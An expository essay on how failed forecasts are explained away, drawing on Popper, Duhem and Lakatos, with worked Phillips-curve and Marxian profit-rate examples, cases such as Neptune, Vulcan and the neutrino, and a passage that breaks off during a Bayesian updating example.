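# Unfalsifiable Forecasting: How Failed Predictions Are Explained Away, and How to Detect It

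## What a forecast claims and how it can escape failure

An unfalsifiable forecast is a prediction that no observation could contradict. Some forecasts are unfalsifiable from the start because their wording allows any outcome. Others become unfalsifiable after they fail, when the forecaster saves the underlying theory by changing a part of the reasoning that nobody can observe. Philosophers of science have argued about such rescues for more than a century, mostly with examples from physics. Economics offers many well-documented cases because economists regularly use quantities that nobody can measure to forecast ones that statisticians later do measure, such as inflation, output and unemployment.

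A forecast here means a statement about a future observation. The outturn is what observers later record, and the forecast error is the outturn minus the forecast. If a forecaster expects inflation of 3% and the statistics office reports 2%, the error is −1 percentage point.

Suppose an economist announces in January that inflation has an 80% chance of rising by half a point by December. The forecast rests on a core claim, the part of the theory that the economist is unwilling to give up. In this case, the claim is that low unemployment pushes inflation up. To get a number from it, the economist needs measured data, such as the current unemployment rate, and auxiliary assumptions, for instance about how strongly inflation responds and whether oil prices will stay stable. The economist also needs a value for the natural rate of unemployment, or u*, the rate at which inflation would hold steady.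 u* is a hidden variable, a quantity that economists infer from the same data they want it to explain, because no survey measures it.

### Falsifiability

The usual standard for judging such a forecast comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), first published in German in 1934. Popper called a theory falsifiable if it rules out at least one possible observation. By this definition, "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, since no weather could contradict it. More formally, a theory is falsifiable if it contradicts at least one conceivable statement of particular fact, and the more such statements it contradicts, the more information it gives about the world. A forecast that inflation will rise by between 0.4 and 0.6 points therefore gives more information than a forecast that inflation will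 rise.

Popper based this definition on an asymmetry between proving and disproving a general claim. No number of black ravens proves that all ravens are black, because the next one may be white. But a single family of white ravens in the New York zoo (Popper's example) would disprove the claim by ordinary deductive logic. Popper cautioned that scientists should not drop a theory over a few stray reports; they need a counterexample that other people can check.

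Probabilities complicate this picture. An economist who is 80% confident has allowed for a miss one time in five, so the forecast permits flat inflation in December. Popper recognized that, strictly speaking, no finite set of observations contradicts a statement of probability. A fair coin can land heads any finite number of times in a row. The probability of twenty heads in a row is about one in a million, but anyone who believes the coin is fair should expect such a run eventually if the tossing goes on long enough.

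Popper proposed, as a rule of method, that scientists should treat a probability hypothesis as refuted when they can reproduce deviations from it, especially deviations that keep going in the same direction. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Falsifiability*, point to a similar rule that the mathematician Cournot put forward in 1843, that very unlikely events should count as impossible. Under either rule, a record of forecasts can count against a forecaster even though a single miss cannot. If someone makes twenty independent forecasts at 90% confidence, and the 90% is right, the chance of ten or more failures is about seven in a million. Someone still has to choose how improbable is too improbable. Popper argued that the exact cut-off hardly matters in physics, because a single reading of gas pressure reflects an enormous number of molecular collisions, but it matters more for a forecaster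 with only twenty outcomes.

The fact that a forecast could have failed is also weak evidence that the forecaster knew anything. Olszewski and Sandroni illustrated this with an urn containing balls of up to ten colours. An expert earns a fee for naming a colour that cannot come up, but pays a penalty if that colour is then drawn. An expert who has never looked inside can pick one of the ten colours at random. Whatever the urn contains, the guess has a one in ten chance of being refuted, so it is profitable on average if the penalty is small enough. Olszewski and Sandroni then proved that, for theories about an endless stream of data, an ignorant expert can choose at random among falsifiable theories in a way that makes refutation very unlikely, whatever the data turn out to be and however large the penalty. They also constructed a test with a different rule for rejecting theories, which an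 informed expert would accept and an ignorant one would refuse.

### Duhem's problem and the fallen pendulum

If a forecast carries no probability and the outcome flatly contradicts it, something in the reasoning was wrong, but the failure alone does not show what. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment can never refute a single hypothesis, only the whole group of hypotheses used to derive the prediction. If a core claim T and auxiliary assumptions A and B together imply an observation P, and P does not occur, then at least one of T, A and B is false, but it need not be T. Popper accepted this point and included it in his own account of refutation.

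One of Duhem's cases shows how a rescue works. The physicist Neumann had proposed that the vibrations in polarized light run parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener deduced from this that a certain arrangement of light beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. He saw no such bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré pointed out that anyone who tied brightness to the average potential energy instead could accept Wiener's result and keep Neumann's proposition. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a living patient from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and inspect each wheel.

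*The Parable Of The Fallen Pendulum—Part 1* (2024), John Wentworth's post on the web forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem with a story about a physics class. The students use Newtonian mechanics to calculate that a pendulum will take about 3.6 seconds to swing out and back. When they release it, the stand tips over and the pendulum falls to the floor. The students record a period of 0.0 seconds because the weight isn't moving, and conclude that they have strong evidence against Newtonian mechanics. When the professor objects, they suspect an excuse made up in hindsight.

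In *The Parable Of The Fallen Pendulum—Part 2* the professor lists the assumptions behind the prediction of 3.6 seconds, and the students check them one at a time. They find that force still equalled mass times acceleration, within measurement error, that gravity still pulled at about 9.8 metres per second squared, and that they had solved their equations correctly. But the assumptions about geometry were wrong, because the top of the string had moved, the string had not stayed straight, and the floor had pushed on the weight. One student complains that sorting the good assumptions from the bad after the event still looks like hindsight. The professor answers that any precise prediction comes with an unspoken second one, that if the number is wrong then one or two of the inputs are wrong, more likely the geometry than the laws of motion. That second prediction could also have failed. If the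 video had shown the stand upright and the string taut, the result would have been serious evidence against Newton's laws.

The students had some reason for their suspicion, though. A reader replying to *The Parable Of The Fallen Pendulum—Part 1* imagined them accusing the professor of inventing a new "necessary premise" after every failure, and admitted being unsure how to answer. Another reader's partial answer was that the professor had drawn a diagram with a fixed support before the experiment, and so had committed in advance to what would and would not count against the theory. Wentworth concedes in a footnote that real science is harder than his story, because in the story every follow-up check came out as expected.

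Philosophers disagree about how far Duhem's problem reaches. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, W. V. O. Quine extended it from physics to all knowledge and held that a person could keep any belief, whatever happened, by making drastic enough changes elsewhere. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's own thesis does not go so far, because not knowing which assumption to blame does not mean that a workable substitute is always available. Ivanova notes that Duhem gave no rule for choosing where to put the blame and left the matter to the scientist's intuition. Joy's distinction is useful for forecasting because it lets one check, for a particular model, whether a saving adjustment always exists and whether anyone could tell if it is correct.

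### A one-line inflation forecast

Economists call the link between unemployment and inflation the Phillips curve. The textbook chapter *Inflation, Unemployment, and the Phillips Curve* gives a common version, in which this year's inflation equals last year's, minus a multiple of the gap between unemployment and its natural rate, plus a "supply shock". Leave out the shock for now and set the multiple at 0.5:

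change in inflation = −0.5 × (u − u*)

Unemployment, u, is 4%, and the economist believes that the natural rate, u*, is 5%. The gap, u − u*, is −1 point, so inflation should rise by 0.5 points. By December, inflation has not moved. The economist sets the change in inflation to zero, solves for u*, and announces that the natural rate must have been 4% all along.

The same step works for other outturns. Rearranging the equation gives u* = u + 2 × (change in inflation), and with unemployment at 4% the results look like this:

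| Change in inflation (points) | Forecast error (points) | Value of u* that removes the error |
|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | +1.5 | 8% |
| +0.5 | 0 | 5% |
| 0 | −0.5 | 4% |
| −0.5 | −1.0 | 3% |
| −1.0 | −1.5 | 2% |

The change in u* is always exactly twice the forecast error, so the new estimate contains no information beyond the error itself. The equation does rule out a fall in inflation of more than two points, because that would require a negative natural rate of unemployment, which is impossible. But for every outcome within the range anyone expected, there is an acceptable u*.

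The economist may be right. If the natural rate really was 4%, inflation would have stayed flat, and correcting the original estimate of 5% was the proper response. But inflation would also have stayed flat if low unemployment had no effect on it, and one result isn't enough to tell which explanation is true. In the pendulum story, the students had a video of the stand tipping over, which they could watch without assuming anything about a pendulum's period. The economist has no such independent evidence for the new value of u*, only the failed forecast that the new value is meant to explain.

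The economist could also adjust something other than u*. Suppose that inflation had risen by 0.25 points. A natural rate of 4.5% would account for that, and so would a natural rate of 5% with a multiple of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The economists Hall and Kudlyak show that, in the basic Phillips curve generally, data on inflation and unemployment are not enough to determine both the natural rate and the slope, which is their name for the multiple. Another possible adjustment is to the inflation rate that people expect. *Low Inflation Bends the Phillips Curve* (2019) finds that the usual versions of the curve broke down almost completely from the 1990s, and attributes part of the breakdown to central banks, which had convinced the public that inflation would stay near a fixed low rate. Even after allowing for that change, the slope appears to have flattened. These are serious explanations supported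 by data, but they let an economist whose inflation forecast fails choose among several repairs, and the basic data on inflation and unemployment will not settle the choice.

The economist's response to the following year's data is more revealing. With u* now at 4%, a fall in unemployment to 3% should raise inflation by half a point. An economist who stands by the 4% risks failing again. But if inflation stays flat a second time and the economist moves u* to 3%, the core claim has survived two bad years without ever being put at risk of refutation. Popper proposed rules against this kind of evasion, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos later asked whether a series of revisions leads to new predictions that succeed.

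### Four escape routes

Re-estimating a hidden equilibrium, as the economist did with u*, is one of four common ways to explain away a failed forecast. In all four, the forecaster keeps the core claim and changes something else.

1. Re-estimating a hidden equilibrium. The forecaster decides that the level towards which the economy was heading, or around which it was balanced, was different from the one in the forecast.
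2. Invoking an unobservable shock. The economist could have left u* at 5% and said that some outside force took half a point off inflation during the year. The textbook equation has a term for exactly this. Sometimes the force is easy to verify, as when the price of oil collapses. Sometimes the only sign of it is the forecast error.
3. Redrawing a trend line. A forecaster expects output to return to its long-run path. Output stays low for ten years, the forecaster fits the path again with those years included, and the new line passes close to where output already is.
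4. Postponing the event. A predicted crash fails to arrive on time, so the forecaster keeps the crash and moves the date.

Popper explains in a footnote that the claim that a run of heads will eventually end in tails is unfalsifiable, because the tails may come after one toss or after a thousand. The claim becomes testable if it limits the number of tosses. A forecast that a crash will happen "eventually" has the same defect, and a forecaster who extends the deadline every time it passes ends up making a forecast with no deadline.

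An unfalsifiable statement is not necessarily false or meaningless. Popper complained that critics kept attributing to him the view that such statements are meaningless, when he had only wanted to separate statements that experience can test from those it cannot. He thought that some untestable ideas, such as the speculation that matter consists of atoms, had helped science advance. A forecast that there will be another recession, with no date, cannot be refuted and is almost certainly true, but it is not much use to someone deciding whether to take out a loan this year.

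## When saving a theory is legitimate: Popper and Lakatos

Popper accepted that a determined believer can always bring a theory back into agreement with the facts, and he did not want to ban every attempt. *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* tries to separate good rescues from "conventionalist stratagems", named after the conventionalists, philosophers who held that the laws of nature are human conventions. In their view, no experiment can overturn a law, because physicists rely on those same laws to decide which clocks and measuring rods are accurate. Popper thought this position was consistent and that he could not defeat it by argument. He also conceded that nobody can tell whether a theory is falsifiable from its wording alone, because that depends on what its supporters do when a test goes against them.

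### Popper's rules

Popper listed four stratagems and proposed a rule against each:

- Add an assumption made up for the occasion. Popper would accept a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the theory easier to refute than before.
- Redefine a term. An economist whose predicted recession fails to arrive could start calling any slowdown a recession. Popper allowed new definitions, but he wanted scientists to treat the result as a new theory and test it again from the beginning.
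- Blame the observer, who may have measured badly or lied. Popper's answer was that anyone who rejects a repeatable experiment should do so on the strength of another experiment.
- Blame the theorist, on the grounds that somebody cleverer will one day derive the awkward result from the theory. Popper gave no weight to derivations that nobody had yet produced.

He made an exception for excuses such as putting a single unrepeatable reading down to a faulty measurement, which he considered harmless.

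For forecasting, the rule about auxiliary assumptions matters most. Popper's example of a good auxiliary assumption was the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, that no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. Pauli introduced it when certain predicted lines failed to appear in the light from atoms, and it went on to explain much more, including the layout of the periodic table. Popper's bad example was the contraction hypothesis of FitzGerald and Lorentz. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for signs that the Earth was moving through the ether, the medium physicists thought carried light, and found none. FitzGerald and Lorentz suggested that objects shrink in the direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. Popper wrote that this hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences, but he later had to correct that claim.

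When the economist lowered the estimate of the natural rate of unemployment from 5% to 4% after inflation failed to rise, the theory became no more testable, so the revision fails Popper's rule. If the economist adds that the rate fell because the workforce has aged and older workers lose their jobs less often, the theory rules out more than it did before, because it now implies that regions with older workers should have lower natural rates. Someone can test this by checking whether unemployment in those regions can fall further before wage growth speeds up.

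Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, added that scientists must agree before a test which observations would refute the theory. He doubted that psychoanalysts had ever done this. In 1919 he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it with his theory of inferiority feelings, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this case it had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. He thought Adler's theory and Freud's could each explain a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one equally well. Einstein, by contrast, had predicted that starlight would bend by a definite amount as it passed the Sun, and photographs of an eclipse could have shown that it didn't.

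### Hard core and protective belt

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, admired Popper's standards but thought that scientists rightly hold on to theories for longer than those standards allow. *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* describes an imaginary physicist before Einstein's time who uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet. When the planet strays from that path, the physicist suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on it, works out where the unseen planet must be, and asks an astronomer to look. The unseen planet would be too small for any existing telescope to detect, so the astronomer spends three years getting a bigger one, and finds nothing.

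The physicist then suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the unseen planet. A satellite is sent to look for the cloud and finds nothing, so the physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. A second satellite finds no magnetic field. Either the physicist thinks of another explanation or everyone forgets the matter, and in both cases nobody gives up Newton's theory.

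Lakatos concluded that Newton's laws forbid a planet to move in a particular way only if no other influence is acting on it. Philosophers call this condition a ceteris paribus clause, from the Latin for "other things being equal". No one can search the whole universe for other influences, so when a planet moves in a way the laws seem to forbid, anyone who wants to keep the laws can say that the clause was false.

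So Lakatos stopped judging theories one at a time. In the full essay, published in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), he judged whole series of them, which he called research programmes. A programme's core claims, such as Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation, form its hard core. Around the core lies a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, and when a prediction fails, scientists change the belt. Lakatos saw nothing wrong with this in itself. He asked two things about each change:

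1. Does the new version predict some fact that the old version gave no reason to expect? If so, the change is theoretically progressive.
2. Have observers confirmed any of those new predictions? If so, it is also empirically progressive.

A series of changes that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other is degenerating. The physicist in the story met the first condition every time, because each suggestion came with a new prediction that somebody could check. But none of the predictions came true, so the series was degenerating.

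Lakatos required every revision to predict something new, but he asked for confirmation only occasionally, because a good programme can go through a long run of failures before an improvement turns them into successes. He thought scientists should abandon a programme when a rival explains everything it explained and also successfully predicts new facts, and that failures alone were not enough reason to abandon it.

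Lakatos also gave credit for revisions that scientists had planned before any prediction failed. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, orbiting a fixed Sun. He knew this model was false and knew roughly which corrections would come next: a Sun that also moves, then several planets, then planets with size. Lakatos called such a plan the programme's positive heuristic. A planned revision is less suspicious because the scientist had reasons for it other than a failed prediction.

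In his 1973 radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos gave the return of Halley's comet as an example of a new fact. Other theories at the time treated comets as warnings from God, or as bodies that travel in straight lines. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that the comet of 1682 would come back about 76 years later, around the end of 1758, and it did. Lakatos exaggerated when he said that Halley had calculated the return to the minute. Halley gave only an approximate date, and when the mathematician Alexis Clairaut refined the calculation shortly before the comet arrived, his date was still off by about a month. The prediction was still impressive, because nobody without Newton's theory had any reason to expect the comet.

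### Neptune, Vulcan and the neutrino

Astronomers have twice had to explain why a planet strayed from its calculated course, and the two cases ended differently. By the 1840s Uranus was well off its calculated course, and some astronomers wondered whether Newton's law of gravity might be slightly wrong at great distances. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France assumed instead that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and used the errors in its predicted course to calculate where that planet must be. On 23 September 1846, the day Le Verrier's letter reached the Berlin Observatory, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune within one degree of the position he had given. Le Verrier was partly lucky, since both he and Adams had put the planet much too far from the Sun.

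In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was shifting by about 38 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could account for (later estimates raised this to 43). He suggested that an unseen planet or a group of smaller bodies was orbiting inside Mercury's path. A French country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then announced that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him, believed him, and calculated an orbit for the planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers watched for it on the predicted dates and during eclipses. Two of them thought they had seen it in 1878, but nobody could confirm the sightings, and photographs of eclipses between 1901 and 1908 showed no sign of it.

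As the searches failed, the single-planet explanation became hard to defend, but matter too faint or scattered to see could still have caused the shift. In 1906 the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger attributed it to dust around the Sun, much as Lakatos's imaginary physicist resorted to a cloud. In 1915 Einstein calculated a shift of 43 seconds of arc from his new theory of gravity, without assuming any extra matter. Lakatos observed that Mercury's orbit had been one of many unsolved puzzles for Newton's followers and became a refutation only once someone had a better explanation.

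The neutrino looked less promising than either planet when Pauli proposed it in 1930. In beta decay, a radioactive nucleus emits an electron. The nucleus loses a fixed amount of energy, so every electron should carry about the same amount, but James Chadwick had found in 1914 that their energies varied continuously. Pauli suggested that an unseen particle carried off whatever energy the measurements left over, which makes the neutrino uncomfortably similar to a natural rate of unemployment calculated from a forecast error. As late as 1936, the physicist Paul Dirac mocked the idea of an "unobservable particle" introduced to make the energy add up. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy inside the nucleus instead.

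Besides balancing energy, Pauli's particle had to carry spin, a property of particles that physicists believed was also conserved. Its spin solved a separate puzzle about the nitrogen nucleus. The particle also led to a new prediction. If every decay releases a fixed amount of energy and an unseen particle takes a share, no electron can carry more than the full amount, so the range of electron energies must have a sharp upper limit. Nobody knew whether this limit existed, but by 1934 experiments by W. J. Henderson supported it. Bohr was unimpressed because he thought a theory in which energy is conserved only on average could eventually accommodate that result too.

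In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that neutrinos would pass through matter so easily that there was no practical way to observe one. They did not anticipate nuclear reactors, which produce neutrinos in enormous numbers. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines announced that they had detected neutrinos beside a reactor in South Carolina, at a rate of about three an hour.

In 1859, nobody could have distinguished the case for Vulcan from the case for Neptune by examining the reasoning. The same man had used the same method, which had already succeeded once, and had again told astronomers where to look. Believing in Vulcan was reasonable then, but much less so by 1908, when half a century of searches had left only proposals that were harder to check. The neutrino's supporters, by contrast, could point to a confirmed prediction within four years, though they had to wait another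 twenty-two for the particle to be detected.

Lakatos's two conditions do not always give a clear verdict. He thought that Bohr's conversion to the neutrino in 1936 was premature, since the best data on one much-studied element still contradicted Enrico Fermi's theory of how neutrinos behave. He also wrote that it was "very doubtful" whether the neutrino programme was progressive or degenerating between 1936 and 1950, and that the verdict after 1950 was still not clear. He was writing fourteen years after Cowan and Reines detected the particle. Lakatos could not apply his own test with confidence even then, so forecasters shouldn't expect quick answers from it.

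### Marx's falling rate of profit

For both Popper and Lakatos the standard example of a bad rescue was Marxism. One of Marx's economic claims shows the difficulty in numbers. In the third volume of *Capital* (1894), Marx argued that the rate of profit tends to fall as capitalism develops. He defined it as

rate of profit = s / (c + v)

where c is the capital tied up in machinery and materials, v is the capital spent on wages, and s is surplus value, the part of the value added by workers that they do not receive as wages. Marx believed that only labour adds new value. If firms keep buying machinery to replace workers, c grows relative to v + s, and the rate of profit goes down. But Marx also listed "counteracting" influences, among them harder work, lower wages, cheaper machinery and foreign trade.

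Suppose that workers add 200 units of value in total:

| Situation | c | v | s | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Firms install more machinery | 400 | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| Wages also fall | 400 | 50 | 150 | 33% |
| Machinery also gets cheaper | 200 | 50 | 150 | 60% |

The profit rate can end up higher or lower than it started. Unless someone specifies how strong the counteracting influences are, the claim rules out no profit rate. Defenders can take a fall as the tendency at work and explain a rise by saying that the counteracting influences were temporarily stronger.

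Respected thinkers have reasoned as Marx did. Northcott's *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics* traces a tradition in economics to John Stuart Mill's view that a theory should describe underlying tendencies, and that economists then add "disturbing causes" in each case. Physicists do the same. A feather that blows upwards doesn't refute gravity, because they can measure the wind separately and check that it was strong enough. Appealing to a disturbing cause becomes a problem when the only evidence for it is the result it is supposed to explain.

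The formula also rules out more than the table shows. Wages cannot fall below zero, so s cannot exceed the value that workers add, and the rate of profit cannot exceed (v + s) / c. If workers add 200 and c reaches 2,000, the rate is at most 10%, however low wages go. Marx's claim is therefore incompatible with a rate of profit that stays high while c keeps growing relative to the value added. Cheaper machinery can stop c from growing, but economists can at least estimate whether it has. The claim still needs a date, because without one any period of high profits might be too short for the limit to matter.

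Some defenders have tried to measure the counteracting influences directly. Deepankar Basu and Panayiotis Manolakos did this with American data for 1948–2007. The profit rate alone moved much like a random series, but after allowing for several of these influences, they found a downward trend. This was a real test because the trend could have been flat or upward. It is less decisive than it sounds, because sixty years of data from one country leave a lot of room for choosing which influences to include, and because other theories also predict a squeeze on profits, for instance from stronger unions or foreign competition.

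There is also a theoretical objection. The economist Nobuo Okishio proved in 1961 that if firms adopt only techniques that cut their costs at current prices, and real wages stay the same, the general rate of profit cannot fall. Marxists still argue about whether his assumptions are fair to Marx.

Popper thought that Marx's early predictions, such as those about the "coming social revolution", had been testable and had turned out false, and that Marx's followers had then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. In his view, this reinterpretation made Marxism irrefutable, whereas psychoanalysis had been irrefutable from the start. Lakatos pointed out that "refuted" and "irrefutable" apply to different things: observation had refuted particular versions of Marxism, with definite auxiliary assumptions, but no observation could refute the core that every version shared.

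By Lakatos's account, Marxists wrongly predicted that workers would become absolutely poorer, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrial country, that socialist countries would have no revolutions, and that their interests would not conflict. They explained workers' rising living standards by a theory of imperialism, and found other explanations for the revolution in Russia, the uprisings in Berlin and Budapest, and the quarrel between Russia and China. Lakatos objected that Marxists had "cooked up" all these explanations after the event.

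But Le Verrier and Pauli had also made their proposals after the event. By Lakatos's own rules, the Marxist explanations are at fault only if they predicted nothing new or their new predictions failed. In the talk he asserted that Marxism had never successfully predicted a striking new fact. His verdict may be right, but he didn't check what else followed from each explanation, which his method requires.

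### What economists made of it

Lakatos's student Spiro Latsis brought the method into economics in a 1972 article on the theory of the firm. As Mäki recounts in *Method and Appraisal in Economics, 1976-2006*, Latsis argued that in the standard theory, a firm's market situation left it only one possible course of action. Economists had moved from models in which all firms sell identical products to models of "monopolistic competition", in which products differ slightly. Latsis saw no new predictions in the change and called the programme degenerating. He preferred theories about how people inside firms actually make decisions.

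He was right that economists would take more interest in psychology. He looks less right about monopolistic competition, which became useful in studying international trade, cities and growth after economists combined it with increasing returns to scale. Mäki suggests that a more generous verdict might now be fair, although the meaning of the term has shifted. Mäki also notes that Latsis compared two programmes but measured the progress of only one.

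According to Dow (2013), in *Formalism, rationality, and evidence*, Mark Blaug, who wrote on the history and methods of economics, complained that economists praised falsification and then went looking for confirmations. He put Popper's question to any research programme: what events would lead its members to reject it? The economist Richard Lipsey recalled that in conversation Blaug would settle for economists saying what evidence would conflict with their theories.

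After the financial crisis, some economists kept the theory that markets tend towards equilibrium and blamed the crisis on restricted competition, unequal information or distorted incentives. Dow suggests that one could classify these explanations as "immunising stratagems", another name for Popper's conventionalist ones. Whether the label fits depends on what the economists do next. Someone who blames distorted incentives can test that explanation by checking, for example, whether lenders who sold their mortgages on made worse loans than lenders who kept them.

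Hands (1993), in *Popper and Lakatos in Economic Methodology*, concluded that neither philosopher offers economists a suitable guide for accepting or rejecting theories. Economists often predict only the direction of a change, and a poor theory can easily get that right. Testing a theory may change what people expect, and so change the conditions of the test. Economists also count it as progress when someone explains a familiar fact with fewer assumptions, though this does not count under Popper's rules. Hands thought that strict falsificationism would "virtually destroy all existing economic theory", with no guarantee that anything truer would replace it.

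Many of Hands's colleagues came to agree with him about Lakatos. Mäki remembers a 1989 conference on Capri, which Latsis sponsored, as a "happy funeral" for Lakatos's approach to economics. But Hands was asking which theories economists should accept. Whether a particular revision, made after a failed forecast, has any consequences that someone could check is a narrower question. An economist may have good reasons to keep a theory with a poor record, but should still say whether the revision has such consequences.

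### Predicting and fitting

If economists mostly explain facts they already know, it matters how strongly those explanations support a theory. Philosophers call this accommodation, as opposed to prediction. Northcott argues that accommodation is usually the weaker evidence because it seldom eliminates rival explanations. Suppose the dollar rises today. Traders may expect higher interest rates, manufacturing figures may have been good, or another country may be in political trouble. All of these explanations fit the rise equally well, so the rise isn't evidence for one over the others. Far fewer people will have correctly predicted the rise yesterday, and their success is evidence for their explanation over its rivals.

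He makes an exception when a theory has no plausible rival, in which case fitting the past is enough. For example, Germany printed money very rapidly in 1923, and nobody has another good explanation for that year's hyperinflation. Fitting is also enough for calibration, which means using data to fill in an unknown number in a theory that everyone accepts. Astronomers can work out the mass of a new moon of Jupiter from its pull on nearby objects, because nobody doubts the theory of gravity.

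An economist who re-estimates the natural rate of unemployment after a failed forecast takes the link between unemployment and inflation for granted, even though the failure is a reason to doubt that link. The economist would probably describe this work as calibration.

Northcott adds that economists sometimes have few rival theories to consider because they have excluded the others in advance. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz explained a link between money and national income partly by assuming that people confuse changes in prices with changes in real value. Jess Benhabib and Roger Farmer later explained the same link with a mathematical model of fully rational people. Both accounts fit the overall data. Economists who insist on rational behaviour are left with only Benhabib and Farmer's model, even though the data did not rule out the other account.

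The argument against insisting on prediction is that economists may be unable to provide it. Northcott cites research showing that forecasts of economic growth more than 18 months ahead are no more accurate than assuming the current growth rate will continue. Too many outside influences interfere, so a theory may describe one influence correctly and still forecast badly.

Known facts are not always weak evidence. Lakatos used "prediction" to include facts that scientists had already recorded. Elie Zahar, who worked with him, proposed in 1973 that a known fact should count as new if the theorist hadn't used it to build the theory. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it, but his equations contained no number he could adjust to get the observed 43 seconds of arc. The Vulcan hypothesis could also produce that figure, but only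 because its supporters could choose the planet's mass and orbit to fit.

### Time limits and the meaning of "ad hoc"

Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, thought that these standards had no practical force. Lakatos let scientists wait for a degenerating programme to recover, but he never said for how long. In his contribution to Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, Feyerabend argued that without a time limit nobody knows when to apply the standards. He argued that setting a limit would expose them to the objection Lakatos had made to a simple version of Popper's standards, which is that if scientists may wait, there is no reason not to wait a little longer.

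Lakatos more or less accepted this. He said it is not dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to improve it, as long as its supporters keep the record public. Elsewhere he suggested that journals and research foundations could reasonably turn such people away. Outsiders can therefore use his standards to judge how a programme has done so far, but its members must decide for themselves whether to carry on. This is a smaller ambition than Popper's, but it is still useful, because an investor can use two forecasters' records to choose between them without knowing which will do better in ten years' time. A forecaster who names a date also sets a time limit for that forecast, even if the theory behind it has none.

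Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of physics, raised a different difficulty: how can anyone know that a revision is ad hoc? In 1959 he showed that the contraction hypothesis, Popper's own example of an ad hoc revision, had testable consequences after all. If objects only shrink as they move, an instrument with arms of unequal length should register changes in the Earth's speed through the ether. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had already built such an instrument and reported in 1932 that it registered no such changes, so the hypothesis on its own was false. Popper admitted the mistake in a later footnote, but replied that the hypothesis was still less testable than Einstein's theory, so being ad hoc is a matter of degree.

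Grünbaum's example suggests some caution about accusing people of evasion, since a revision can look empty because nobody has yet worked out what follows from it. The fair response is to ask its author for a consequence and give them some time to find one.

A worthless prediction can also technically satisfy the rules. A forecaster could add an unrelated claim, say about next year's rainfall, to a failed theory of inflation. If the rain came as predicted, the combined theory would have successfully forecast something new. To rule this out, Lakatos required the parts of a theory to be connected by more than the word "and". He eventually distinguished three kinds of ad hoc revision: those that predict nothing new, those whose new predictions all fail, and those that do not grow out of the programme's main ideas. Identifying the third kind takes judgement, and people who dislike a theory tend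 to see any revision of it as a patch.

A change made only to fit the data can still be correct. When Bohr's early theory of the atom gave the wrong formula for the light from certain molecules, his followers replaced the term m² with m(m + 1) only because the new term fitted the measurements. Lakatos called the change "sadly ad hoc". A few years later, physicists derived m(m + 1) from quantum mechanics.

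## How much a failed forecast should lower belief

Lakatos's conditions apply to a series of revisions, and reaching a verdict may take decades. Someone who has just watched a forecast fail needs to know how much less to believe the theory now. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule, which comes from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, if they can put rough numbers on their beliefs.

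The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.7 means odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. When an outturn arrives,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the outturn if the claim is true ÷ probability of the outturn if the claim is false)

Statisticians call the part in brackets the Bayes factor. If a miss was four times as likely with the claim false as with it true, the odds that the claim is true fall to a quarter of what they were. Even a very unlikely miss leaves those odds unchanged if it was just as unlikely with the claim false as with it true.

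### Sharing the blame

The economist expected inflation to rise, and it didn't. The forecast relied on a core claim, T, that low unemployment pushes inflation up, and an auxiliary assumption, A, that the natural rate of unemployment is 5%. Beforehand, the economist gave T a probability of 0.7 and A a probability of 0.6, and treated them as independent. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that inflation was certain to rise if both were true and had an even chance of rising otherwise.

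| | Probability before | Chance of a miss | Before × chance | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and A both true | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| T false, A true | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Both false | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The last column divides each product by their total, 0.29. The probability of T falls from 0.7 to 0.48, and that of A from 0.6 to 0.31. The economist therefore has good reason to doubt the 5% estimate, but should also be less confident in the core claim.

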